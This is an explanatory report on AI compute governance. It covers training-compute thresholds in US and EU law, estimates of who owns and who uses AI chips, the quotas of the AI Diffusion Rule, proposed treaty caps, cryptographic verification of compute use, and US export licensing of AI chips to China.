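# Limiting and verifying AI compute: concentration limits, cross-border controls and zero-knowledge proofs of compute use

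## Chips, computing operations and cryptographic proof: the basic terms

Compute governance means trying to steer artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, with thousands in a data center, and producing the most capable models takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The field calls both the chips and the operations "compute". Governments already subsidise compute, restrict its export, and use the amount that went into a model to decide which legal duties its developer has. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case for this approach at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to see its importance.

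Suppose a treaty or law allows a company at most 10^26 operations to train any one model, and the company says it used fewer. An inspector could check this by examining the code, training data and finished model, but these are the company's most valuable secrets, and a foreign government would guard its own even more closely. The company (the "prover" in cryptography) therefore has to convince the inspector (the "verifier") without revealing its code, data or model.

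### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute. It is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and they cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds. Finally, its supply is concentrated in very few firms. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work.

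The other inputs to a model are harder to control than compute. Anyone who has downloaded a dataset or an algorithm can pass it on at almost no cost and still keep it. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip that is busy with one customer's work is unavailable to everyone else. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four of their properties, a rating they never give to data, algorithms or skilled people. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. Four of the authors, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, call suspicion on that account healthy in their summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*.

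Quantifiability is the weak point, because chips are easy to count but it is harder to establish how many operations they performed in a given period, and for which model. Sastry and colleagues themselves note that methods for measuring training compute are not yet fully standardised.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. They also warn that close monitoring of compute can leak personal and commercial information and give whoever does it a great deal of power. The risk of leaks makes cryptography attractive here.

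### Capacity, use and the units for each

Compute can mean either the chips that someone can call on (capacity) or the operations those chips perform (use). The basic unit of use is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as one addition or multiplication of numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

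People often confuse the total number of operations with the number per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the FLOP in the legal thresholds as operations per second, but the thresholds count total operations. A cluster that ran at 10^26 operations per second would need about a hundred billion of Nvidia's H100 chips.

US export controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Multiplying by bit length accounts for chips working faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,840 either way. A draft treaty to ban unauthorised work towards superintelligence, published on the website If Anyone Builds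 It, uses this formula to define one H100-equivalent as 15,840 TPP.

*AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, calculates H100-equivalents differently. It divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The two methods can give different results for chips that have no 8-bit mode. A rule that limits capacity therefore has to specify its formula, or two honest parties may calculate different capacities for the same building.

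Chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model does well on its training data. Inference is running the finished model, such as to answer a question. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but Sastry and colleagues note that inference across all users generally takes many times more than training did. Legal thresholds nevertheless count the computation used in training.

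The number of operations a cluster can perform depends on its speed and how long it runs. At an assumed 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 16,000 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^18 operations per second, reaching 10^25 operations in 18 days and 10^26 in six months. A verifier who knows only a cluster's size can therefore work out the most it could have computed since a given date, but not what it actually computed or for whom. The owner may not be the user. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they train on.

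### Estimating one training run

A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run from two facts about the model:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this formula the standard approximation. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

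The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula yields 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. Developers probably calculated their published totals in much the same way, so the agreement shows that the field uses the formula but does not independently confirm how many operations the chips performed.

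One complication in checking such a figure is that many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, *UberWeb* takes N to be the number of parameters active per token. By that rule, training a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier who knew the model's size but not its design might use the full trillion and get 1.2 × 10^26, which is twenty times too high. That error would move the model from below the European threshold to above the Californian one.

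The formula counts only the arithmetic that a successful run needs. Restarts and abandoned attempts also use the chips, so a count taken from the hardware will normally be higher than one calculated from the model. The parties have to agree which count the rule refers to before they argue over a discrepancy.

### Laws that count training compute

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered law with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set reporting requirements for models above it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the threshold remains in state law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's briefing *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The law counts operations used in later fine-tuning and modification as well as in initial training, as Future of Privacy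 Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

New York and Illinois have adopted the same threshold, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that Illinois's governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026. All three states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

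Congress may still block these laws. A House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A draft from Senate negotiators would override them, Stan reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The developer may argue in that notice that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. According to *The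 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026.

Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10^25, falls above the European threshold and below the American one. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted around fifteen models between the two thresholds in May 2026 and only three above 10^26. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites an Epoch projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. She sees no strong technical basis for the thresholds. She argues that developers can distil a large model into a small one that keeps much of its ability, and that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a query, which a training threshold doesn't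 count. Some EU governments also worry that the numbers are outdated, but as of April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

Pistillo and colleagues accept most of this and conclude that a threshold should work as a filter that picks out models for a closer look. This fairly describes the laws in force, which don't cap compute. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties but may keep training. A rough count is often enough for a reporting rule. A cap would give developers a much stronger reason to undercount, so the counting method would have to withstand attempts to cheat it.

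Developers currently make the first count of their own training compute. Under the EU rules, the provider calculates the figure itself, which the law firm Bird & Bird's guide *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls a self-assessment. The Commission can investigate afterwards, but only if it has some reason to. Of the three states, only Illinois will require yearly outside audits, starting in 2028, and only for developers that already qualify as large frontier developers. A company that wrongly calculated 9 × 10^25 operations for its biggest model might therefore never be audited.

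### Five terms from cryptography

Relying on evidence instead of the developer's word requires a few tools, which the example of a delivery firm can illustrate. The firm's van may drive at most 20,000 kilometres a year. The firm keeps a logbook of every trip but does not want the inspector to learn who its customers are.

A hash is a short string of characters, perhaps 64, that serves as a fingerprint of a file. A fixed procedure computes it from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. If the procedure is sound, nobody has a practical way to produce two different files with the same hash.

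A commitment uses such a fingerprint to fix data without revealing it. At the end of January, the firm adds random characters to the month's pages, so that the inspector cannot test guesses about their contents, then hashes the result and gives the inspector the hash. If there is a dispute in June, the firm can reveal the pages and the added characters, and the inspector can confirm that the pages are the ones from January. The commitment does not show that the pages are accurate, because the firm could have invented trips before committing to them.

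A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A firm that signs its monthly hashes cannot later deny having sent them, unless it can plausibly claim that someone stole the key.

An attestation is a signed statement, usually from a piece of hardware, about what the machine is and what software it is running. In the van example, a sealed mileage recorder would sign its readings together with its own model and software version. The inspector would then have to trust the recorder's manufacturer and the seal, but not the firm's bookkeeping.

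A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The firm could prove that the trips in its twelve committed logbooks add up to less than 20,000 kilometres, and the inspector would not learn the addresses, the dates or even the total. The inspector checks the proof by calculation, so does not need to trust the firm. The computing effort is the main obstacle to using such a proof for a training run of 10^25 operations, though it is trivial for a van's logbook.

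These checks cover only the records that the firm has chosen to produce. If it keeps a second van with no recorder or logbook, every hash will still match, every signature will still be valid, and the proof about the declared trips will still be correct. Specialists would say that the evidence lacks completeness of declaration, meaning that it does not establish that the declared vans, or chips, are all there are. To establish that, the inspector has to go back to physical traces such as garages and fuel bills or, for compute, chip sales and electricity use.

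## Limits on how much compute a country, company or project may hold

Limiting concentrated compute requires knowing who has how much. There is no public register of AI chips, so most of the available figures come from Epoch AI, which bases them on company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100 chips, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These shares are now a year old. Epoch AI left out early 2026 because the data were not yet final.

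### Owners, users and totals

Companies rank differently by the compute they use than by the compute they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much compute five leading developers had available in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. OpenAI probably had the most, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, though it owns very little hardware. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, used about 1.6 million, roughly a third of what Google owned. The rest went to Google's cloud customers and to Google products such as recommendation systems.

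A limit on ownership would therefore barely affect OpenAI, even though OpenAI would be the first company to reach a limit on use. Companies can also transfer capacity without selling chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Ownership itself can be unclear. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without a strict legal test, and outside investors own part of some data centers through joint ventures. A limit on ownership would give companies good reason to set up more of these ventures.

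A share also needs a total to divide by. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. Epoch calculates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Dividing the September estimates by each total gives these shares:

| Developer | Compute used, Dec 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million running | Share of 12 million running |
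|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 8.7% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 7.9% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 6.0% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 5.0% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 3.1% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | 30.6% | 38.3% | 51.1% |

With a 10% ceiling on any one developer's use, no developer would have exceeded the limit on the first total, OpenAI would have on the second, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have on the third. Epoch wrote in May that the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's compute, but their combined share in the last column is slightly more than half.

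A company's chips and the world's chips have to be counted the same way when calculating the company's share of compute. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are chips sold, and some were still waiting for installation, so dividing them by the 12 million that may have been running worldwide would wrongly give Google a 42% share. Allowing three months for installation in both figures gives about 4 million out of 16 million, which is again a quarter.

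The estimates are rough. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so an outsider could not tell whether the laboratory was over a limit of 1.5 million. It is also unclear whose compute to count when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Epoch estimates that including this would add around 25% to OpenAI's total. A legal limit would have to specify how to count such compute and rely on figures from the companies, with some way to check them.

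Country shares vary even more with the method. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 5% when measured in operations per second and around 11% when measured in electrical power, presumably because the chips available in China do less work per watt. Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2025, about three-quarters of GPU cluster performance was located in the United States and 15% in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. It also counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this count doesn't account for their size or use.

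Epoch's 5% also leaves out smuggled chips and the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That is about half a percent of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so it hardly affects the ranking of countries. It would matter a great deal, though, to a limit of tens of thousands of chips.

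### Why limit compute at all

People want to limit compute holdings for several reasons, which often conflict. One is market power. A 2024 policy brief for T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum attached to Brazil's G20 presidency, argues that every AI start-up depends on a few cloud and chip companies, some of which sell their own AI models. It cites research showing that the largest academic model used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industrial one. The brief gives equal weight to political power, arguing that a few people in a few countries decide how AI develops and everyone else has to live with the results.

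Governments have been more concerned with national security. The fullest attempt at a numerical limit so far is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. It was meant to keep the most advanced models and the clusters that could train them away from countries of concern, and to keep the United States in the lead.

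Others want to slow the whole field. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superhuman AI built with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

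Spreading compute more evenly would not slow AI development. If a law limited every company to 15% of the 20 million H100-equivalents, a company at the limit would have 3 million. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, these could perform 10^27 operations in ten days, ten times the American reporting threshold. A cap on training runs would not prevent concentration, because Google could obey it and still own a quarter of the world's chips. The Diffusion Rule limited compute abroad partly to keep most of it in the United States, the concentration that the T20 brief criticizes. Anyone who proposes a limit has to say which of these problems it addresses.

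### A quota for each country

The Diffusion Rule sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. Adversaries, including China, remained effectively shut out. Every other country, from Iceland to India, got the same quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. This equals about 49,900 H100s, at 15,840 TPP each. A government could double its quota by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips.

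The Bureau of Industry and Security set the quota and planned to review later years' allocations annually with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Each export licence application had to include a firm purchase order. The Bureau would have used this paperwork to add up the TPP it had licensed to each country and published the running total. It would normally have approved applications until a country reached its quota and refused them afterwards. Chips that broke or left the country would no longer have counted towards the quota.

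This method had several gaps. Each buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The running total covered licensed chips, so it apparently excluded these orders. Thirty buyers at the limit could together have received more chips in one year than the country's three-year quota. Buyers had to certify their own compliance with the limit, so a group of shell companies could have exploited the exemption until someone discovered that they were linked.

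The other large gap, a deliberate one, was that a local company that accepted American security conditions could apply to become a "validated end user" with its own allocation. This allocation began at 633 million TPP in each country in early 2025 and rose to 5.06 billion in 2027, about 320,000 H100s, or more than six times the national quota. Several such companies could operate in one country, and none of their chips counted against its quota. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), the aim was to give foreign firms a reason to adopt American standards. The quota therefore limited only buyers that the Bureau had not vetted, and a country could hold far more than its quota.

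The quota of 49,900 H100s may also have been too high. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted these countries to be able to develop any model short of the frontier. But a country that put its whole quota into one cluster running at 40% of peak speed could have performed 10^26 operations in about two months. The same rule required a licence to export the parameters of models trained with more compute than that. The quota would therefore have kept countries behind the frontier only if the chips were spread among many owners or the frontier kept advancing.

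A quota set as a fixed number of TPP becomes stricter each year as the world's stock of AI compute grows, even if no one decides to tighten it. The quota equalled about 0.25% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled that year. If it tripled in each of the next two years, the quota would equal less than 0.03% by the time it expired.

The quota was never tested in practice because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it.

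### Limits on where a company puts its chips

The Diffusion Rule set percentage limits on where large cloud companies could place their AI compute. A company with its headquarters in the United States or one of the eighteen partner countries could apply for a single authorisation to build data centers in most countries. With this authorisation, it could place at most 25% of its AI compute outside the United States and the partner countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. The total included AI compute owned by the company's parent companies and subsidiaries.

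A company of Google's size, with 5 million H100-equivalents, would have had to keep at least 2.5 million of them in the United States. It could have put up to 1.25 million outside the group, spread over at least four countries because of the 7% limit. A single country could have received up to 350,000, seven times that country's own quota.

Percentage limits do not become outdated as fixed quotas do, because the allowance grows with the company. For the same reason, they do not limit the company's total compute. Once a company reaches the limit in a country, it needs about thirteen more chips elsewhere for each chip it adds there.

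A dishonest company would hide chips to get around a quota, but it could get around a percentage limit by declaring chips that don't exist. Suppose a company has 5 million H100-equivalents in total, with 450,000 of them, or 9%, in one restricted country. If it claims a total of 6.5 million, the share falls to 6.9% and the company appears to comply. A verifier would therefore have to confirm that the declared chips at home exist, as well as look for undeclared ones abroad. The 50% ceiling on some US chip sales to China is also a ratio, so the verifier there has to check both numbers.

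The location limits counted only what a company owned. If different companies owned and operated a cluster, the Bureau required both to hold an authorisation, but a customer that only rented time on the cluster was neither its owner nor its operator. A cloud company could therefore have rented capacity from a local operator without adding to its own foreign share.

### Caps on clusters and training runs

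The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits projects rather than countries or companies. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For models that existed before the treaty, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility open to inspection.

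These numbers are very low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and about 30 had used more than 10^25, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster limit would affect few private individuals but many universities and small companies.

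The cluster limit supports the limits on training, and some arithmetic shows how. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second:

10^22 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18 days

A run a hundred times larger takes a hundred times as long, or about five years. Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, and 50% of peak:

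| Limit reached by 16 H100s | 16-bit, 40% of peak | 8-bit, 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval required) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training of older models) | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban on all training) | 5 years | 2 years |

A verifier is safer using the faster column, because the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation. Switching to shorter numbers therefore lets a violator finish a run sooner without reducing its counted compute. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could cross the lowest threshold within weeks at either column's speed. The drafters accept this because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless.

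Splitting a run over many small clusters is harder to deal with. Sixty groups of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in a month at the slower rate, if the slow connections between them caused no delay. The hardware would have cost about $30 million in 2025, which plenty of companies can afford. The draft forbids this by counting chips that work together on a task as one cluster, wherever they are. It also restricts research into training across separate sites. But inspectors would still have to find the groups, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to locate.

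A technical body would manage the numbers. Its head could change them at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to it. The drafters point out that arms treaties have long used numerical caps. For example, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But a training run leaves no trace of its size comparable to the seismic signal from an explosion, which other countries can measure from a distance.

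The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes much higher caps in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He would limit the total compute behind any AI output to 10^27 FLOP and the speed of any system to 10^20 FLOP per second. A hundred thousand H100s at full 16-bit speed run at about that rate and would reach the total cap in almost four months. The speed limit matters because a model that stays within the total cap could still become more powerful by running on a very large number of chips.

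Each country would impose Aguirre's caps on the AI systems it hosts and could adjust them later. A standards body, such as the US agency NIST, would define how to count compute. It would have to decide, for example, whether a large model's compute counts towards the total for a small model distilled from it. Aguirre counts compute used in both training and operation, and notes that guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exclude more.

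The thousandfold gap between the two proposals reflects different aims more than different evidence. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, and they leave a margin for better algorithms. Aguirre wants his caps to prevent superintelligence. He would handle less extreme systems through licensing and legal liability, conceding that compute is a blunt tool for them. Nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, so neither number is based on a measurement of risk.

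### Limits on a company's share

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a direct cap on a company's share of the world's compute. The closest proposal is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December 2026. Large developers would have to publish monthly reports, subject to independent checks, on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would also limit the share of compute that the largest laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. It targets five laboratories, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving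 AI* (2026).

This bill would limit how a company uses its compute without limiting how much it has. Epoch estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. A company at the cap on research could do more research by serving more customers. The bill would also depend on sorting work into categories that overlap. When a company's own engineers use its model to write training code, the operations look much like those for a paying customer. An auditor would need to know who was using the model and why, and could not learn this by counting chips.

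Competition law can also reduce a company's share. An authority can block a merger, forbid an exclusive contract or, in extreme cases, seek to break up a company. It defines a market and judges case by case whether a company has too much power in it, without setting a compute limit in advance. American authorities often begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

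If owning AI compute were a market, Google's 25% share would contribute 625 points. The other four large American owners hold 46% between them, which would contribute at least 529 points and, if none is larger than Google, at most about 1,070. The five together would contribute between 1,150 and 1,700 points, and the smaller owners would add little. By this test, ownership is probably not highly concentrated. The supply of chips clearly is. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total compute, and that share alone would contribute more than 3,600 points. An authority would more likely examine something customers buy, such as chips or cloud computing, so a case would depend heavily on which market the authority chose.

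The T20 brief recommends that governments use competition policy to separate compute hardware from the software tied to it, and that they support open standards for cloud computing, which would make it easier for customers to change supplier. It also recommends that countries build shared public facilities. These would lower the large companies' share by adding compute elsewhere, but the amounts needed are very large. To bring the five companies from 71% down to 60%, others would have had to add about 3.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 while the five bought none. At $500,000 for 16 chips, that is around $115 billion, though newer chips give more computing for the money. Public compute can give universities and poorer countries access that they now lack, but it is unlikely to change the shares much.

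### Objections and replies

Many limits favour the companies that are already largest. Under the Diffusion Rule, a foreign company with validated status could hold about 320,000 H100s in a country by 2027, while a company of Google's size could already hold 350,000 and would be allowed more as it grew. The rule did give foreign companies a way to build large clusters, but it tied American companies' allowance to their existing size. A cap on training runs has a similar effect, since companies that trained large models before the cap could keep them. This advantage is smaller, because developers have released many of those models openly and anyone can run them.

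A more basic worry is that a government that controls computing has power over everyone who depends on computing. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre admits that national limits would look a lot like nationalising computation. He thinks this is safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies, and says that officials could measure usage without seeing data or models. The MIRI draft is more intrusive, because inspectors would see the code and data of every run above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. This is a strong answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting a definite increase in state power to avoid a danger they consider remote.

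Limits also give up the benefits of scale, which both the Bureau and Scher et al. count as a drawback. The MIRI draft reduces it by letting people keep using existing models and by allowing exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Those exceptions help specialised systems, but a general model that is good at medicine would still be subject to the cap. The T20 brief responded differently in 2024, arguing that larger models might not be much better. That argument is less convincing now, since Epoch AI still describes growing compute as the main physical trend behind progress at the frontier.

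Countries object that a limit set by someone else infringes their sovereignty. The quota group included India and almost two dozen NATO members, and the Carnegie Endowment warned that these countries might see the rule as coercion. It added that the limits would affect only the few countries able to build very large data centers. The T20 brief objects even more strongly to chips that a foreign government could monitor or switch off remotely, and would allow them only where countries agree on narrow uses such as autonomous weapons.

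A quota like the Diffusion Rule's will work only as long as buyers have no good alternative. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied against the rule, and industry critics argued that quotas would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. Biden administration officials replied that China could not make enough advanced chips to export many. The figures so far support the officials. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

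Better algorithms are the most serious problem for any fixed cap on training. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. To keep capability constant, governments would have to cut every limit by two-thirds each year. The limit on clusters would fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and would eventually cover ordinary computers.

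For this reason, the MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient training. Its drafters call this restriction controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think the caps would fail without it. Aguirre accepts that his caps would become harder to maintain and might one day be irrelevant, but argues that they would gain valuable time.

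## Licensing chips that cross a border

Export licensing is the only limit on another country's compute that a government has enforced at scale. U.S. officials decide on each application whether the buyer may have that batch of chips, but they set no total for China. China's supply consists of the chips they approve, the chips its own factories make, and the chips smuggled in.

### From classification to delivery

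An exporter starts by classifying the chip. The strictest category of US controls begins at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and an H100, at 15,840, has more than three times that. The controls also cover some slower chips with high performance for their silicon area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small ones.

The exporter then looks at where the chip is going. The rules are strictest for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Because a company in Singapore may belong to one in Beijing, the exporter also has to trace the buyer's ultimate parent company and check the buyer against lists of banned companies and military users. An independent German company can normally buy an H200, the H100's successor with faster memory, without a licence, but the German subsidiary of a Chinese company needs one and will almost certainly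 not get it.

If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies online to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which consults other departments. For years, officials reviewed applications to send advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", refusing them unless there was an unusually good reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", officials start with no default answer. A licence names the parties and the quantity and may carry conditions.

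There is less evidence of where chips are after delivery. American officials can visit a buyer, but in China they need the government's cooperation. Nvidia also visits customers' sites to confirm that its products are still where they are allowed to be. Such a visit shows only that the chips were in the building that day. Diversion usually involves an intermediary in a permitted country, who orders the chips as the declared buyer and later passes them to the real one, so every document in the licence file may look correct.

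### Why US law applies to chips made in Taiwan

Many of the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan reach their buyers without passing through the United States. The US claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export law to a foreign-made item if the maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose key equipment is based on American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, and chip designers depend on American design software. TSMC therefore needs US permission to ship a fast AI chip to China, even one that a Chinese company designed.

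The rule works because losing access to American tools would badly hurt TSMC. It also depends on TSMC knowing its real customer. In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found silicon made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC then suspended shipments to a different Chinese customer whose order matched that silicon.

### The January 2026 rule

The controls began in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link-speed test, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has under a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. Controls on high-bandwidth memory followed in December 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule added country quotas in January 2025. The Trump administration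 stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. Late that year Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. A January 2026 rule put this into effect, and another in November dealt with chips that customers use remotely.

The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved some sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if it was already on sale in the United States, has a TPP below 21,000 and can exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes per second with its memory. The memory limit matters because a model repeatedly reads its parameters from memory as it generates an answer, so memory speed often determines how fast it runs. The H200 qualifies easily, at about 15,800 TPP and 4,800 GB/s. AMD's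 MI325X qualifies narrowly, at about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 GB/s, and the Bureau may well have set the limits to include it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, the B200, exceeds both limits.

Only chips exported from the United States qualify. The presumption of denial still applies to shipments from other countries and to shipments to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company could therefore receive H200s in Shanghai under the rule but not at its own data center in Singapore. Chips from Taiwan must go to the United States first, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them and an independent laboratory tests them. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no stake in the sale. It checks every shipment but may test only a sample that it picks from each batch.

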